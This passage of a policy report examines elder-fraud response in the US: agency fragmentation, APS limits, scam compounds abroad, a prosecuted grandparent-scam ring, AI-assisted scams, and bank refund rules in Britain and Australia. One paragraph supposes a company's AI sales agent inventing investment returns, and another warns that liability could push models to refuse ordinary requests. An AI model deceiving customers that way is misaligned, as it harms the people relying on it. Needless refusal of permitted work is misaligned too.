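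Congress has not gone nearly as far. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act, introduced in July 2026, would make companies tell people when they are talking to an AI, protect sensitive conversations and end deceptive design, LeadingAge reports. The Strategic Task Force on Scam Prevention Act, which a House subcommittee approved in September, would have the FTC and the Justice Department convene a task force that consults banks, dating apps, cryptocurrency firms and makers of generative AI. *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts* (Bracken, 2026) quotes the bill's co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, arguing that such companies "see things we don't". As described, the task force would consult companies about their strategies without obliging them to share what they see, and neither bill would make an AI developer report a scam.

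### Who should receive the reports?

An American who wants to report a scam has too many choices, and each recipient does something different with the report.

| Recipient | Who usually reports | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| APS | Professionals and relatives | Visit the victim and offer services |
| Local police | Victims and their families | Open a criminal investigation |
| FBI's complaint centre (IC3) | Victims | Look for patterns and alert investigators |
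| FTC | Consumers and other agencies | Add the report to a database for law enforcement |
| Treasury | Financial firms | Make suspicious activity reports available to authorised investigators |

A report to one of these bodies, such as a bank's report to the Treasury, does not reliably reach the others. If a son calls APS about his mother's payments to a fake fiancé, the caseworker may learn a lot about her but have no way to know that six other women are paying the same account.

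#### GAO's findings

*Consumer Protection* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 13 federal agencies were working against scams and that none knew of a government-wide strategy. The government had no common definition of a scam and no overall estimate of losses. The FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) each collected complaints, but in ways that prevented an exact count of those about scams.

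GAO made 16 recommendations, chiefly that the FBI lead work on a national strategy. At least 13 were still open in July 2026. To explain why, the agencies pointed to each other or to Congress. The CFPB was waiting to see what the FBI and the FTC did. The FBI was waiting for legislation before settling on a definition, although GAO pointed out that agencies could agree on one without a new law. When asked to help estimate total losses, the FBI said the FTC was better placed to do so, and the FTC said it already published estimates.

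The FBI had also paused its work on the strategy so it could respond to a presidential order. *Executive Order 14390* (Federal Register, 2026), signed in March, calls for an action plan against foreign criminal groups and a new unit to coordinate federal work against them. The order could help agencies cooperate better on the largest scam operations. In GAO's view, it does not replace a strategy for scams as a whole, which would also have to cover complaints, definitions and work with businesses.

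In October, a report by Democrats on the Joint Economic Committee similarly found that cooperation with companies remained fragmented and voluntary, according to ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026). According to the same article, the European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore can hold technology, telecoms or financial companies liable for doing too little to protect customers from scams, but the United States has not gone that far.

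#### Proposals to join things up

Several bills would improve coordination. One would create ReportScams.gov, a single website where victims could report a scam and get help. The site would automatically send each complaint to the appropriate federal and state agencies, according to Legis1, a site that covers legislation. That would have spared Schildhorn separate calls to the Philadelphia police and the FBI, but it would not have made either act on a case in which he had lost no money.

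Senator Katie Britt's bill, introduced in November, would set up a White House office to coordinate federal, state and private work against fraud. It would also draw up a common "lexicon of fraud", close to the shared definition GAO wanted. Schoeff's *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the Senate would act on the bill before the end of the year. The TRAPS Act would create a Treasury task force on payment scams, costing about $1 million over five years. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Wants a New Payment-Scam Task Force* (2026) objects that the task force would produce only advice.

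It is unclear whether any of these lead agencies could do the job. Yvette Clarke, a Democrat on the House committee considering the FTC bill, said the Trump administration had "systematically undermined" the FTC. A new task force would not help much if the agency running it had lost the staff or the will to enforce the law.

#### Anti-scam centres in Singapore and Australia

Other countries have people who receive scam reports work alongside people who can act on them. Singapore's police opened an Anti-Scam Centre in 2019, and staff from several banks now work there with the officers. When a victim reports a payment, an officer can ask the bank's staff there to trace it or freeze the receiving account without going through the bank's ordinary channels. The police also use information from banks to contact people who may not know they are being scammed.

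The police say their interventions have prevented large losses, but any such estimate depends on assumptions about what the victims would otherwise have paid. Total losses still rose from about S$650 million in 2023 to S$1.1 billion in 2024, five years after the centre opened. They might have been higher without it, but a fast response evidently isn't enough to stop losses from rising when scammers keep finding new victims.

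Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in July 2023, is part of the consumer regulator. It combines reports from the public, banks and government agencies, and runs temporary teams of companies and officials that each work on one kind of scam. Australians reported losing A$2.03 billion in 2024, 26 percent less than the year before. Over the same period, losses reported to the FBI rose 33 percent, Winters notes, so the Australian fall was not just part of a worldwide trend. The centre may not have caused it, though, because Australian banks were introducing their own checks and delays at about the same time.

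An American centre could build on the FBI's Operation Level Up by combining complaints the FBI receives with information from banks, platforms and AI companies. But it would still need APS. An 82-year-old whose bank has just blocked a payment to her "fiancé" may be frightened, ashamed and certain that the bank is wrong. An APS caseworker could sit down with her, which neither the FBI nor the bank is likely to send someone to do.

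## What can investigators do if the perpetrator is abroad or automated?

Adult Protective Services can do very little to a scammer unless that person has been identified and is within reach of a state court. Federal investigators do catch scammers abroad, but it often takes years, and operations that police raid tend to start again elsewhere. If software holds the conversations, arresting the people who talk to victims will matter even less. But somebody still has to collect the money, and when victims pay in cash, that person is often close enough for local police to arrest.

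### Tools for a perpetrator with an address

A nephew who lives with his aunt might be emptying her savings account, or she might have sent the money to an unknown caller abroad who had cloned the nephew's voice.

| APS tool | Against the nephew | Against the caller |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | A caseworker can question him and check his answers against bank statements | The number is false, so there is nobody to question |
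| Removal from the home or from control of the money | A court can order him out, and the aunt can revoke his power of attorney | The caller was never in the home, and the aunt makes the payments herself |
| Protective order | Police can arrest him if he breaks it | The court has no name to put on the order and nobody to serve it on |
| Abuse registry | It can keep him out of jobs in care | There is no name to list |
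| Referral for prosecution | A local prosecutor can charge him | Police must identify the caller, and another country must then arrest and extradite them |

If investigators learned the caller's name, a court could issue the order, but a man in Cambodia has no reason to fear an Arizona injunction. Being barred from working in an Arizona nursing home probably wouldn't affect him either.

Arizona is a good test because its agency has unusually strong powers. According to Arizona Adult Protective Services' *Year in Review Report* (2024), a law signed in April 2024 lets the agency seek a protective order on a vulnerable adult's behalf. Its public registry lists perpetrators' names and birth dates for 25 years. Nursing homes, residential care homes and home health agencies must check the registry and may not hire anyone on it. These checks could stop a dishonest carer from moving on to another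 client, but they do nothing about a stranger on the phone.

Arizona's Adult Protective Services cannot substantiate an allegation unless it has identified a perpetrator. If the evidence shows exploitation but the perpetrator is unknown, the agency records the allegation as "verified" instead, which it says happens often when the scammer worked electronically or lives abroad. Caseworkers can use this label to acknowledge the crime and help the victim, but Arizona's count of substantiated cases leaves out many scams that the agency has confirmed. If other states do something similar, that would help explain the low national substantiation rate for financial exploitation.

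### How the trade works abroad

Many of the slower scams come from compounds in Southeast Asia. In *A Wicked Problem* (2026), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in the region's scam operations. About three-quarters of the compounds are in the Mekong region, which includes Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Some cover more than 500 acres and have supermarkets, casinos and armed guards, while other operations fit into a single apartment.

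Recruiters deceive most of the workers about the job or the conditions. Bosses then force them to defraud people and sometimes sell them to other compounds. The UN office regards these workers as victims of trafficking and says states should not punish them for being trafficked. The person who defrauds an older adult may therefore also be a trafficking victim.

The money usually goes first to money mules' bank accounts. Launderers convert it to cryptocurrency, move it between wallets and sell it to brokers, who return it to the banking system. Separate groups often handle these jobs, so someone who launders money for several scam operations may never have spoken to a victim. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) quotes a UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) official who compares the arrangement to "corporate franchising", with the same networks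 selling laundering, trafficking and stolen data. JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) notes that this specialisation makes individuals much harder to prosecute.

UNODC estimates that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. An older estimate is that scam syndicates were stealing about $64 billion a year worldwide at the end of 2023. The trade may have grown, but we cannot tell how fast from these figures because the first covers all scams and the second only those run by organised groups.

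### A grandparent-scam ring that prosecutors caught

Family-emergency scams can be run from houses rather than compounds, as Oscar Manuel Castanos Garcia did in the Dominican Republic. An FBI agent's affidavit in the Justice Department's *Government's Motion for Detention* (2025) describes each step of his scam. The callers were people reading from a script, but they told much the same story that Gary Schildhorn heard.

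1. Managers bought lists of older Americans and loaded them, region by region, into ordinary telemarketing software. They made the calls over the internet so that they seemed to come from American numbers.
2. An "opener" posed as a grandchild who had crashed a car after two glasses of wine. The script gave the name of a public defender and asked the grandparent to keep the call secret.
3. A "closer" posed as the lawyer and told the victim how to hand over the cash.
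4. A "runner" in the victim's area usually ordered a rideshare to collect the package. One told the driver that his grandmother was sending university documents.
5. The runner kept about 15 percent. A money transmitter then charged 8 percent to get the rest to the Dominican Republic.

If a victim handed over $10,000, about $7,800 reached the operators, who then paid the callers a percentage. The ring therefore spent more than a fifth of the money on collecting and moving it.

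Investigators identified over 400 victims, whose average age was 84 and who lost more than $5 million in total. According to the Justice Department's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty*, a grand jury indicted the defendants in May 2024, and Dominican authorities arrested several of them in August 2025 at the United States' request. By July 2026, Castanos Garcia and three others had pleaded guilty, and a judge had sentenced a fifth man to four years in prison. Two alleged runners were still at large.

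This is a good result, and it shows that legal action can succeed against a ring in another country. But it came more than three years after most of the money transfers in the affidavit, and some of the victims, given their age, had probably died by then.

### How far arrests can go

The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that it had acted in more than 400 scam cases, against more than 800 defendants, since President Trump ordered a crackdown in March. *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026) reports that other countries extradited 30 defendants to the United States, less than 4 percent of the total. Many of the others did not need extraditing, and a stranger calling from a false number may be nearby. In one case, gang members in Georgia prisons allegedly used smuggled phones to tell people that they had missed jury duty and must pay a fine.

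Even if all 800 had worked in Southeast Asian scam operations, they would make up less than 0.3 percent of the estimated workforce. That comparison slightly understates the effect on the operations, because prosecutors try to charge leaders, and losing a manager hurts an operation more than losing a forced worker. The Scam Center Strike Force, a federal team formed in 2025 to pursue cryptocurrency fraud from the region, has charged men it accuses of running a compound in Myanmar.

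Extradition can take years. South African police arrested six romance-scam suspects in Cape Town in 2021, but they were not handed over to the FBI until 2026, according to CBS News' *6 suspects accused of swindling American women out of $6 million*. Defendants who are extradited can receive long sentences. In May 2026 a federal judge in Pittsburgh gave Stefano Zanetti, a Canadian extradited from Panama, more than 15 years for defrauding older people, the Justice Department reports. Such sentences might deter some organisers, though probably less than lighter penalties imposed quickly and reliably.

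Foreign police can also make the arrests themselves. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* describes an operation in which the Dubai police and Thai authorities worked with American investigators. Local arrests avoid the wait for extradition but depend on honest, willing police, and JURIST's account of the UNODC findings describes corruption as endemic.

### When software does the talking

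Distance and automation create different problems. A caseworker can't reach a human caller in the Dominican Republic, but Dominican police can arrest him. If a chatbot runs on a server in Virginia, the FBI can seize the server the same day, but there is no caller to arrest.

Fully automated scams are not yet well documented. According to Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026), UNODC reports that criminals use AI to write phishing messages, translate, and fake voices and faces during live calls. None of the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed up to 2025 reported a scam that ran without people.

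Even if software handled every conversation with victims, people would still choose the targets, control the accounts and collect the money. AI agents could probably do some of this work, such as sorting target lists or registering websites, but they cannot pick up an envelope from a doorstep, and a bank account generally has to be in the name of a real person or business.

The Dominican case suggests that prosecutors would still have people to charge if scammers automated their calls. Of the 13 defendants, the government describes eight as runners, four as people who ran or managed call centres and one as a money launderer. It did not charge any of them simply as a caller, so prosecutors could have charged much the same people even if a model with a cloned voice had replaced every opener and closer.

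#### What an arrest removes

Automation would make a much larger difference to the big romance and investment scams, where most of the work is conversation. In the operation of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues describe, roughly 260 made contact with targets and built trust. Suppose each handled ten conversations at a time, or 2,600 in all. Arresting one worker would end ten conversations, and the boss would need to find one replacement.

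Suppose that software holds all 2,600 conversations. The remaining 40 people can run the operation, and none of them is tied to a particular victim. To reach 26,000 people, the boss would need more computing power but not another 2,340 workers. Arresting the one person who controls the software might stop everything for a day. A partner with a copy of the software and the target list could then start again without rebuilding a compound or recruiting hundreds of people.

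Seizing the accounts, the target list and the cryptocurrency wallets would therefore matter more than arresting the operator, because the partner would have much less to restart with.

Automation might help investigators, because a system that conducts thousands of conversations probably stores them, and investigators who seized its server could identify every victim. In the Dominican case, they had to compile their list of victims from the ring's messages and from police, bank and rideshare records. If automation also meant fewer forced workers, that would be a great good in itself, but it would leave fewer insiders to explain to police and researchers how the business works.

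### Who can be held responsible?

Nobody can prosecute an AI model, but using one gives the operator no defence. Someone who sets software to impersonate a grandchild intends to deceive the grandparent just as much as someone who makes the call themselves.

Fraud would be harder to prosecute if a company told an AI agent to sell investments and later found that the agent had invented the returns. Criminal fraud generally requires an intent to deceive, so a prosecutor would need evidence that someone at the company knew what the agent was doing or deliberately avoided finding out. Customers and regulators might have more success with a civil case, because some consumer protection rules apply to misleading claims regardless of the seller's intent.

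**Money mules** are easier to reach because many live in the United States. *Man Sentenced For Victimizing Arizonans For Elder Fraud Scam Network* (Rossmann, 2026) reports that a New York man received more than ten years in prison for helping to launder nearly $1 million for an international network. But some mules are earlier victims. Deem, an FBI victim specialist, and Lande, a neuropsychologist, write in *Transnational Scam Predators and Older Adult Victims* (2018) that scammers often recruit older people as mules once their savings are gone. A woman may pass on a stranger's money because she believes it will allow her online fiancé to visit her. If she doesn't know the money is stolen, a caseworker's visit is more appropriate than prosecution. If she continues after police warn her in writing, it becomes harder to treat her as innocent.

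**Service providers** also differ mainly in what they know. The rideshare drivers who carried the Dominican ring's cash thought they were delivering documents. By contrast, Markovic describes a broker in Mexico who knowingly sold older Americans' contact details to dozens of scammers. Phone companies, web hosts and social media platforms know that some customers are criminals but usually not which ones. Once investigators point out a particular account, the company has a much weaker excuse for continuing to serve it.

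Section 230, a US federal law, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

**Model developers** are usually the furthest from the theft, and they often cannot tell a scammer's request from an honest one. A lawsuit would be more plausible against a company that lets anyone clone a voice without checking for consent, because the misuse is easy to foresee. Section 230 might not protect that company, since its own system produces the recording. But the victim would have to prove which company's software made the voice, which is nearly impossible if nobody recorded the call. If the scammer downloaded a free model, its developer has no account to close or logs to hand over.

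It would be reasonable to hold developers responsible for careless safeguards without making them pay for every fraud involving their models. Unlimited liability could lead them to make their models refuse ordinary requests.

### Cutting off what scammers share

Investigators can also target scammers' phone numbers, accounts, domains and wallets without first identifying the scammers. This works equally well whether a person or a model writes the messages.

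The Strike Force tried it on a large scale in May 2026. IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) describes "Disruption Week", in which federal agents gave information about specific targets to companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Coinbase and SpaceX. The companies acted against more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, shut down servers and cut network connections. SpaceX's involvement makes sense because satellite internet lets scam compounds operate in remote places. Thai police also arrested seven people.

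| | Case-by-case investigation | Infrastructure disruption |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A suspect and a country willing to arrest them | Evidence linking an account or server to fraud |
| Time | Often years | Days or weeks |
| Whom it protects | Future victims of one group | Current targets of every group using the service |
| Main weakness | Few arrests compared with the size of the trade | Scammers can replace much of what they lose |

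The two approaches support each other. Messages from one suspect's phone can reveal accounts that other rings use, and a closed account can lead investigators to its owner. But the companies in Disruption Week took part voluntarily, so they had no obligation to continue after the meetings ended.

Scammers can replace an internet phone number for almost nothing, but replacing a bank account that can take in large amounts of cash requires a plausible business and someone willing to open the account. In the Dominican case, the ring's runners and the money transmitter's nephew deposited at least $1.39 million, roughly a quarter of the losses investigators identified, into one account in the name of a supposed wholesaler of vaping products. The depositors kept nearly all the deposits under $10,000, the level at which banks must report cash, and typically paid in between $7,000 and $9,500 at a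 time. If the bank had spotted this pattern early and closed the account, that would probably have hurt the ring more than blocking hundreds of phone numbers.

#### Do takedowns last?

The available evidence suggests that most scam operations do not stop after raids. The UN human rights office cites observers who say that scam centres promptly resume or relocate and replace the released workers with new recruits. A UNODC analyst told reporters that the large centres authorities had raided "were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." Scammers moved into villas and other properties, where the analyst said Cambodian authorities would find them much harder to catch. *The Crime & Justice Quarterly* (2026), from UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, reports that operations moved across and beyond Southeast Asia in early 2026.

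In one American case, after authorities seized the Shunda compound in Myanmar, a manager and a supervisor tried to set up the same scheme at a compound in Cambodia, according to Money Laundering News' *Scam Center Strike Force Targets Southeast Asian Scam Centers* (2026). Thai police arrested both in 2026 for immigration violations. The seizure moved the alleged fraud to another country, and only the arrests interrupted it.

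This evidence comes from observers' reports and single cases. Nobody has counted how many conversations a raid ends or measured how long an operation takes to recover. A group that has to leave a fortified compound for a rented villa presumably loses targets and works with smaller teams, even if it survives. Automation would reduce the damage, because a smaller team could keep as many conversations going.

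There is even less evidence about online takedowns. The government published its Disruption Week results two weeks after the event, without reporting how many accounts had come back. The figure of 1.4 million is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts the scammers had in total or how many belonged to people who were talking to victims. A more useful test would follow a sample of the targets and check whether they lost less money over the next few months than similar people whose scammers kept their accounts.

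Reported losses do not yet show whether the Strike Force is effective. Losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud grew by about 46 percent in 2024 and 24 percent in 2025, but the Strike Force began work only in November 2025, so it can account for little of the slowdown.

Warning victims avoids, at least in part, the problem that scammers can open new accounts in minutes, because a victim who has understood the fraud is hard to win back. The FBI says it has directly warned more than 11,000 people in its campaign against scam centres.

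### What local investigators can add

The FBI learned of the Dominican ring through reports from local police departments, along with information from rideshare companies and Dominican police. A single department would have seen each case as a grandmother losing perhaps $12,000 to an untraceable caller. Together, the reports pointed to more than 400 victims and a ring whose members were worth extraditing.

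Local police also made one of the early arrests. In September 2022 the ring told a victim in Texas to send cash to two addresses in Attleboro, Massachusetts. A runner collected the first package, and Attleboro police arrested him when he came for the second. The affidavit alleges that the ring then sent two other people to fetch the second package, and that the same runner was delivering $189,250 in cash four months later. The arrest alone barely slowed the ring, and it would have helped more if investigators had immediately used it to trace the accounts and the people above the runner.

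Police get another chance to trace scammers who come back for more money. The Dominican callers often rang victims two or three more times, for instance to say that a pregnant woman in the other car had lost her baby. If a family reports the first payment quickly, officers may be able to wait for the next courier. The courier will probably be an innocent rideshare driver, but will know where the package is going, and the rideshare company will have a record of whose account ordered the trip.

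APS caseworkers can help because they visit victims at home and have time to listen. Some victims remember little, but Deem and Lande note that others keep every phone number and message. A caseworker can record these, along with bank account names, wallet addresses, parcel tracking numbers and the time a driver called. In 2018, agencies in Ventura and Riverside counties in California were already encouraging caseworkers to send such cases to the FBI's complaint centre or the FTC as well as the local police. These referrals take few resources and can link a local case to others without anyone at the agency having to find the scammer.

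Agencies should do this even when they cannot keep a case open. Since late 2023, Arizona has had a quick way to close cases in which the person turns out not to be a vulnerable adult. Most often, this person is the victim of an ordinary scam who has already dealt with it and doesn't want an investigation. But the scammer may have used the same courier or bank account to target someone who is vulnerable, so the caseworker should ask for those details, and for permission to pass them on, before closing the file.

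Deem and Lande found that local police often lacked the training or resources for cross-border fraud, and that families who reported that a relative was working as a money mule sometimes met with little interest. Victims told Deem that being passed from agency to agency could hurt almost as much as the fraud. A department that cannot investigate the caller can still take a proper statement and look for the courier.

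However, there may be no courier to find. "Goldstein" asked Schildhorn to use a bitcoin machine, which would have sent the money abroad without anyone having to collect or carry it. The machine's operator would still have had the wallet address and perhaps a camera recording, but the recording would have shown only the victim.

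## Can the money be recovered and the victim protected from further loss?

A bank can freeze stolen money only while it is still in the receiving account, so a victim often has just hours to report a transfer. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze 58 percent of the money it pursued, but it pursued less than 1 percent of what older people reported losing. American banks generally don't have to refund a payment the customer made herself, while British banks have had to refund many such payments since October 2024. Adult Protective Services (APS) usually hears about a scam too late to get the money back, but it has a better chance of keeping the victim housed, securing her accounts and preventing another loss.

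### One transfer, hour by hour

Suppose an 80-year-old woman hears her grandson's cloned voice on a Tuesday morning and wires $30,000 to his "lawyer". The receiving account belongs to a money mule in another state. The times and sums below are invented, except for the times in the last three rows, which come from the new federal response deadlines and the median length of an APS investigation.

| Time | Event | Left in the mule's account |
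|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 11:15 am | Her bank sends the wire | |
| Noon | The money arrives | $30,000 |
| 3:00 pm | The mule withdraws $9,000 in cash | $21,000 |
| 6:30 pm | Her real grandson rings, and she realises what has happened | $21,000 |
| 6:45 pm | She calls her bank, which asks the mule's bank to return the money | $21,000 |
| 7:30 pm | Her son helps her file a complaint with the FBI's complaint centre (IC3) | $21,000 |
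| Wednesday, 9:30 am | The mule wires $15,000 abroad | $6,000 |
| 11:00 am | The mule's bank freezes the account | $6,000 |
| 2:00 pm | Her bank reports the case to APS | $6,000 |
| Thursday, 2:00 pm | APS must have responded if it sees an immediate risk | $6,000 |
| The next Wednesday | APS must have responded in any other case | $6,000 |
| Five weeks later | A typical APS investigation ends | $6,000 |

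She gets back at most $6,000 unless someone also intercepts the $15,000 abroad. She could have recovered $21,000 if the mule's bank had frozen the account on Tuesday evening, and the full amount if she had called her grandson and then the bank before the mule's first withdrawal. APS doesn't affect these amounts because it learns of the case three hours after the freeze.

A wire is normally final once the receiving bank accepts it, so the woman's bank can only ask for the money back. The mule's bank may hesitate to freeze the money, because its customer could sue if the report is wrong. The FBI therefore advises victims to request a recall and "any necessary indemnification documents", in which the sending bank promises to cover the other bank's losses if the freeze was a mistake.

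APS sometimes learns of a scam in time to intervene, for instance when a shop manager calls the hotline about a customer who is still buying gift cards. *Addressing Fraud and Scams in APS Service Plans* (Carlson and Holt, 2025), a training manual for California caseworkers, puts stopping or reversing a pending transaction before any longer-term planning, and calls recalling a wire "unlikely but worth trying".

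### How the FBI freezes money

The FBI set up its Recovery Asset Team in 2018 to speed up these requests. The team follows a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain.

1. The victim files an IC3 complaint with full details of the transfer.
2. The team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money.
3. If the mule has already moved money to a second account, and someone supplies the details, the team asks that bank too.
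4. For accounts abroad, the team works with the Treasury's financial crime unit, FBI offices overseas and foreign police.

In August 2025, home buyers who were about to close wired more than $449,000 to a scammer impersonating their lawyers by email. They told their bank, and their real lawyers tried to reach the receiving bank, without success. After the buyers complained to IC3, IC3's team contacted the receiving bank, which confirmed that it was holding the full amount.

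Freezing one account can also protect other victims. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri received fake payment instructions for a property purchase, involving more than $1.3 million. The team had the receiving account frozen and learned that other victims had paid into it. The account's owner was also a scam victim, and the scammers had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government office in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the Oregon bank recalled it.

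The last two rows of this table are calculated from the FBI's totals.

| 2025 | All victims | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the team pursued | 3,900 | 642 |
| Money at stake in those cases | $1.164 billion | $65.4 million |
| Money frozen | $679.0 million | $32.9 million |
| Share frozen | 58% | 50% |
| Share of all losses reported to IC3 | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The 58 percent "success rate" counts only cases in which the team started the procedure. The FBI does not say why it left out the rest, but the procedure works only if a bank has money to freeze. That rules out cash, gift cards and gold that a courier has already collected, as well as transfers that victims report after the account is empty. Cryptocurrency in a scammer's private wallet is also very hard to recover. These gaps matter a great deal for older people because more than half of their reported losses ($4.35 billion) came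 in complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency. They reported losing $257 million through cryptocurrency kiosks alone, nearly eight times what the team froze for them.

Investment fraud, which caused nearly half of older people's losses, made up only 64 of the 642 cases. Most of the others involved fake technical support, hijacked accounts or fraudulent payment instructions, in which victims are more likely to notice the theft quickly.

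Frozen money is not always returned. If five victims have paid into one account and the mule has spent half the money, somebody has to decide how to divide the rest. A quarter of the money frozen in 2025 was in international cases, so a transfer abroad isn't always lost.

### Warning victims before they pay again

Fake investments can run for months, so the FBI can save more money by reaching victims before they pay again than by trying to recover what they have already sent. The FBI began Operation Level Up with the Secret Service in January 2024. In 2025, agents notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and estimated that this saved the victims $226 million, or about $60,000 each.

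That estimate depends on what the victims would have sent without the warning, which nobody can observe. Some would have run out of money or grown suspicious anyway. But the individual cases are persuasive. One victim was about to cash out $750,000 of retirement savings, another was selling a house to invest $500,000, and a third was borrowing $400,000 to send to the scammer.

The agents also referred 38 of the people they notified, or one in a hundred, to a specialist for suicide intervention. In some cases they stayed in contact with a victim until local police arrived. Learning about the scam can be dangerous for a victim, and a phone call from a federal agent is a hard way to find out. A local caseworker could help victims through this, even with no prospect of recovering the money.

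### Why American banks rarely have to refund

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, which someone else makes without the consumer's authority and which bring the consumer no benefit. If a thief uses a stolen bank card and the owner reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, she generally loses no more than $50 and the bank covers the rest.

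A grandmother who sends money because she believes a cloned voice has made an authorised payment, even though the caller deceived her, so the Act gives her no right to a refund. Most bank wires fall outside the Act, but state commercial law has a similar rule, under which a bank can usually rely on an order that its customer really gave.

The distinction made sense for stolen cards, because a bank can guard against thieves with passwords and alerts, while only the customer knows why she is making a payment. But the distinction produces odd results for scams. If the caller persuades the grandmother to read out a security code and then makes the transfer himself, the law generally treats the transfer as unauthorised, but if he persuades her to type in the same transfer, she bears the loss.

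A federal rule usually lets people who send money abroad cancel within 30 minutes of paying, if the recipient has not collected it. Deborah Del Mastro was on the phone with her daughter's supposed kidnappers for five and a half hours, so by the time she hung up, it was probably too late to cancel most of her payments.

### Britain's compulsory refunds

Britain used to rely on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it refunded 68 percent of what their customers lost to scams involving authorised payments, while other firms refunded 17 percent. On 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for eligible payments between British accounts. The victim should normally get the money within five business days, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half.

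British banks do not have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, and they may deduct up to £100. They may also refuse to refund a customer who did not take enough care, for example by ignoring relevant warnings or being slow to report the scam. They may not make the deduction or refuse the refund if a vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to protect herself. Vulnerability therefore gives British customers extra protection, whereas many American states require it before APS will help at all.

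The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, in most cases, transfers between a customer's own accounts. It would not have helped Sharon Brightwell, Del Mastro or Gary Schildhorn, because none of their callers asked for a domestic bank transfer. The woman in the timeline would have a good claim if she and the mule both had British accounts.

#### What the refunds have achieved

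The best evidence on the policy is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR, the regulator, commissioned. It found that firms refunded 65 percent of scam losses, up from 54 percent. The PSR (2026) gives a higher figure, 88 percent, or £316 million by the end of March 2026, because it counts only claims that qualify for a refund. Frontier also counts losses that the rule excludes, such as many payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, so its figure is a better guide to a victim's chance of a refund.

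The chance of recovering the money depends heavily on the bank. Firms' refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 percent, although some of the difference comes from how they record cases. The regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026 because outcomes are still inconsistent, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

The policy also seems to have prevented some scams. In its first year, the monthly value of scam payments was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, or £73 million less over a year. Frontier had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its main evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the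 least cut it by at most 23 percent. Some of this pattern would probably have appeared anyway, since firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year. But banks also told Frontier that the rule had led them to strengthen their checks.

The data contain little information about fake investments. Victims may take around 18 months on average to report these scams, so most of the first year's cases had not yet been reported.

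Some scammers may have switched to payments that the rule does not cover. Reported losses from international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and reported losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The cryptocurrency losses were already growing before the rule began, so the rule can't have caused all of that increase.

#### Cost and carelessness

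Frontier estimates that fraud prevention, claims handling and other work cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The calculation excludes refunds because they move a loss from the victim to the banks without changing its size. But if the rule also caused the entire rise in international scams, and reduced scams that victims had not yet reported as much as it reduced the others, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Fraud might well have grown without the rule, in which case the true benefit is larger.

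There is no sign so far that customers take less care because they expect a refund, as banks have long worried they would. Firms rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of caution in the first 18 months, although some told Frontier they found the test hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. Confirmed cases of customers inventing a scam made up 0.5 percent of claims by value.

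This is less reassuring than it looks, because only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed, and people won't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. Still, the worry about carelessness seems misplaced for the worst scams. A mother who thinks her daughter is in custody isn't thinking about a refund, and someone who believes in a fake investment expects a profit. Carelessness is a more serious concern for small online purchases, where a buyer may knowingly risk buying from a doubtful seller.

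The strongest reason for the United States to copy Britain's rule is that it makes the receiving bank pay half of the refund. In the timeline, the mule's bank lost nothing by waiting until Wednesday morning, and it had little reason to ask why a customer was suddenly receiving $30,000 from a stranger. A bank that has to refund $15,000 each time has good reason to find and close mule accounts. But an American rule with the British exclusions would not cover much of the money that older people lose through cryptocurrency.

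### Australia's wider net

Britain's rule makes payment firms cover the cost of refunds, although many scams begin on social media or by phone. The PSR says technology and telecoms companies must play their part. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework holds those companies to the same "reasonable steps" duty as banks, as Corrs' *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) explains. A victim can seek compensation from a company that fails in its duties, but a company that has met them does not automatically owe a refund.

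Australia's approach could be fairer than Britain's, because a platform that ran the scammer's advertisement might have to share the loss. It is also harder for the victim, who usually cannot know what precautions a company took. *AFCA gets the job as Australia's scams dispute authority* (Libatique, 2026) reports that, to help with this, the government has chosen the Australian Financial Complaints Authority as the single body for disputes across all three industries. The government has also proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000, which would spare people with small claims a long argument about fault.

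Two lawyers, Galvin and Kiley (2026), predict in *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules* that victims will ask their bank for the money and do little to help identify the platform or phone company involved. If so, Australian banks could bear most of the cost too.

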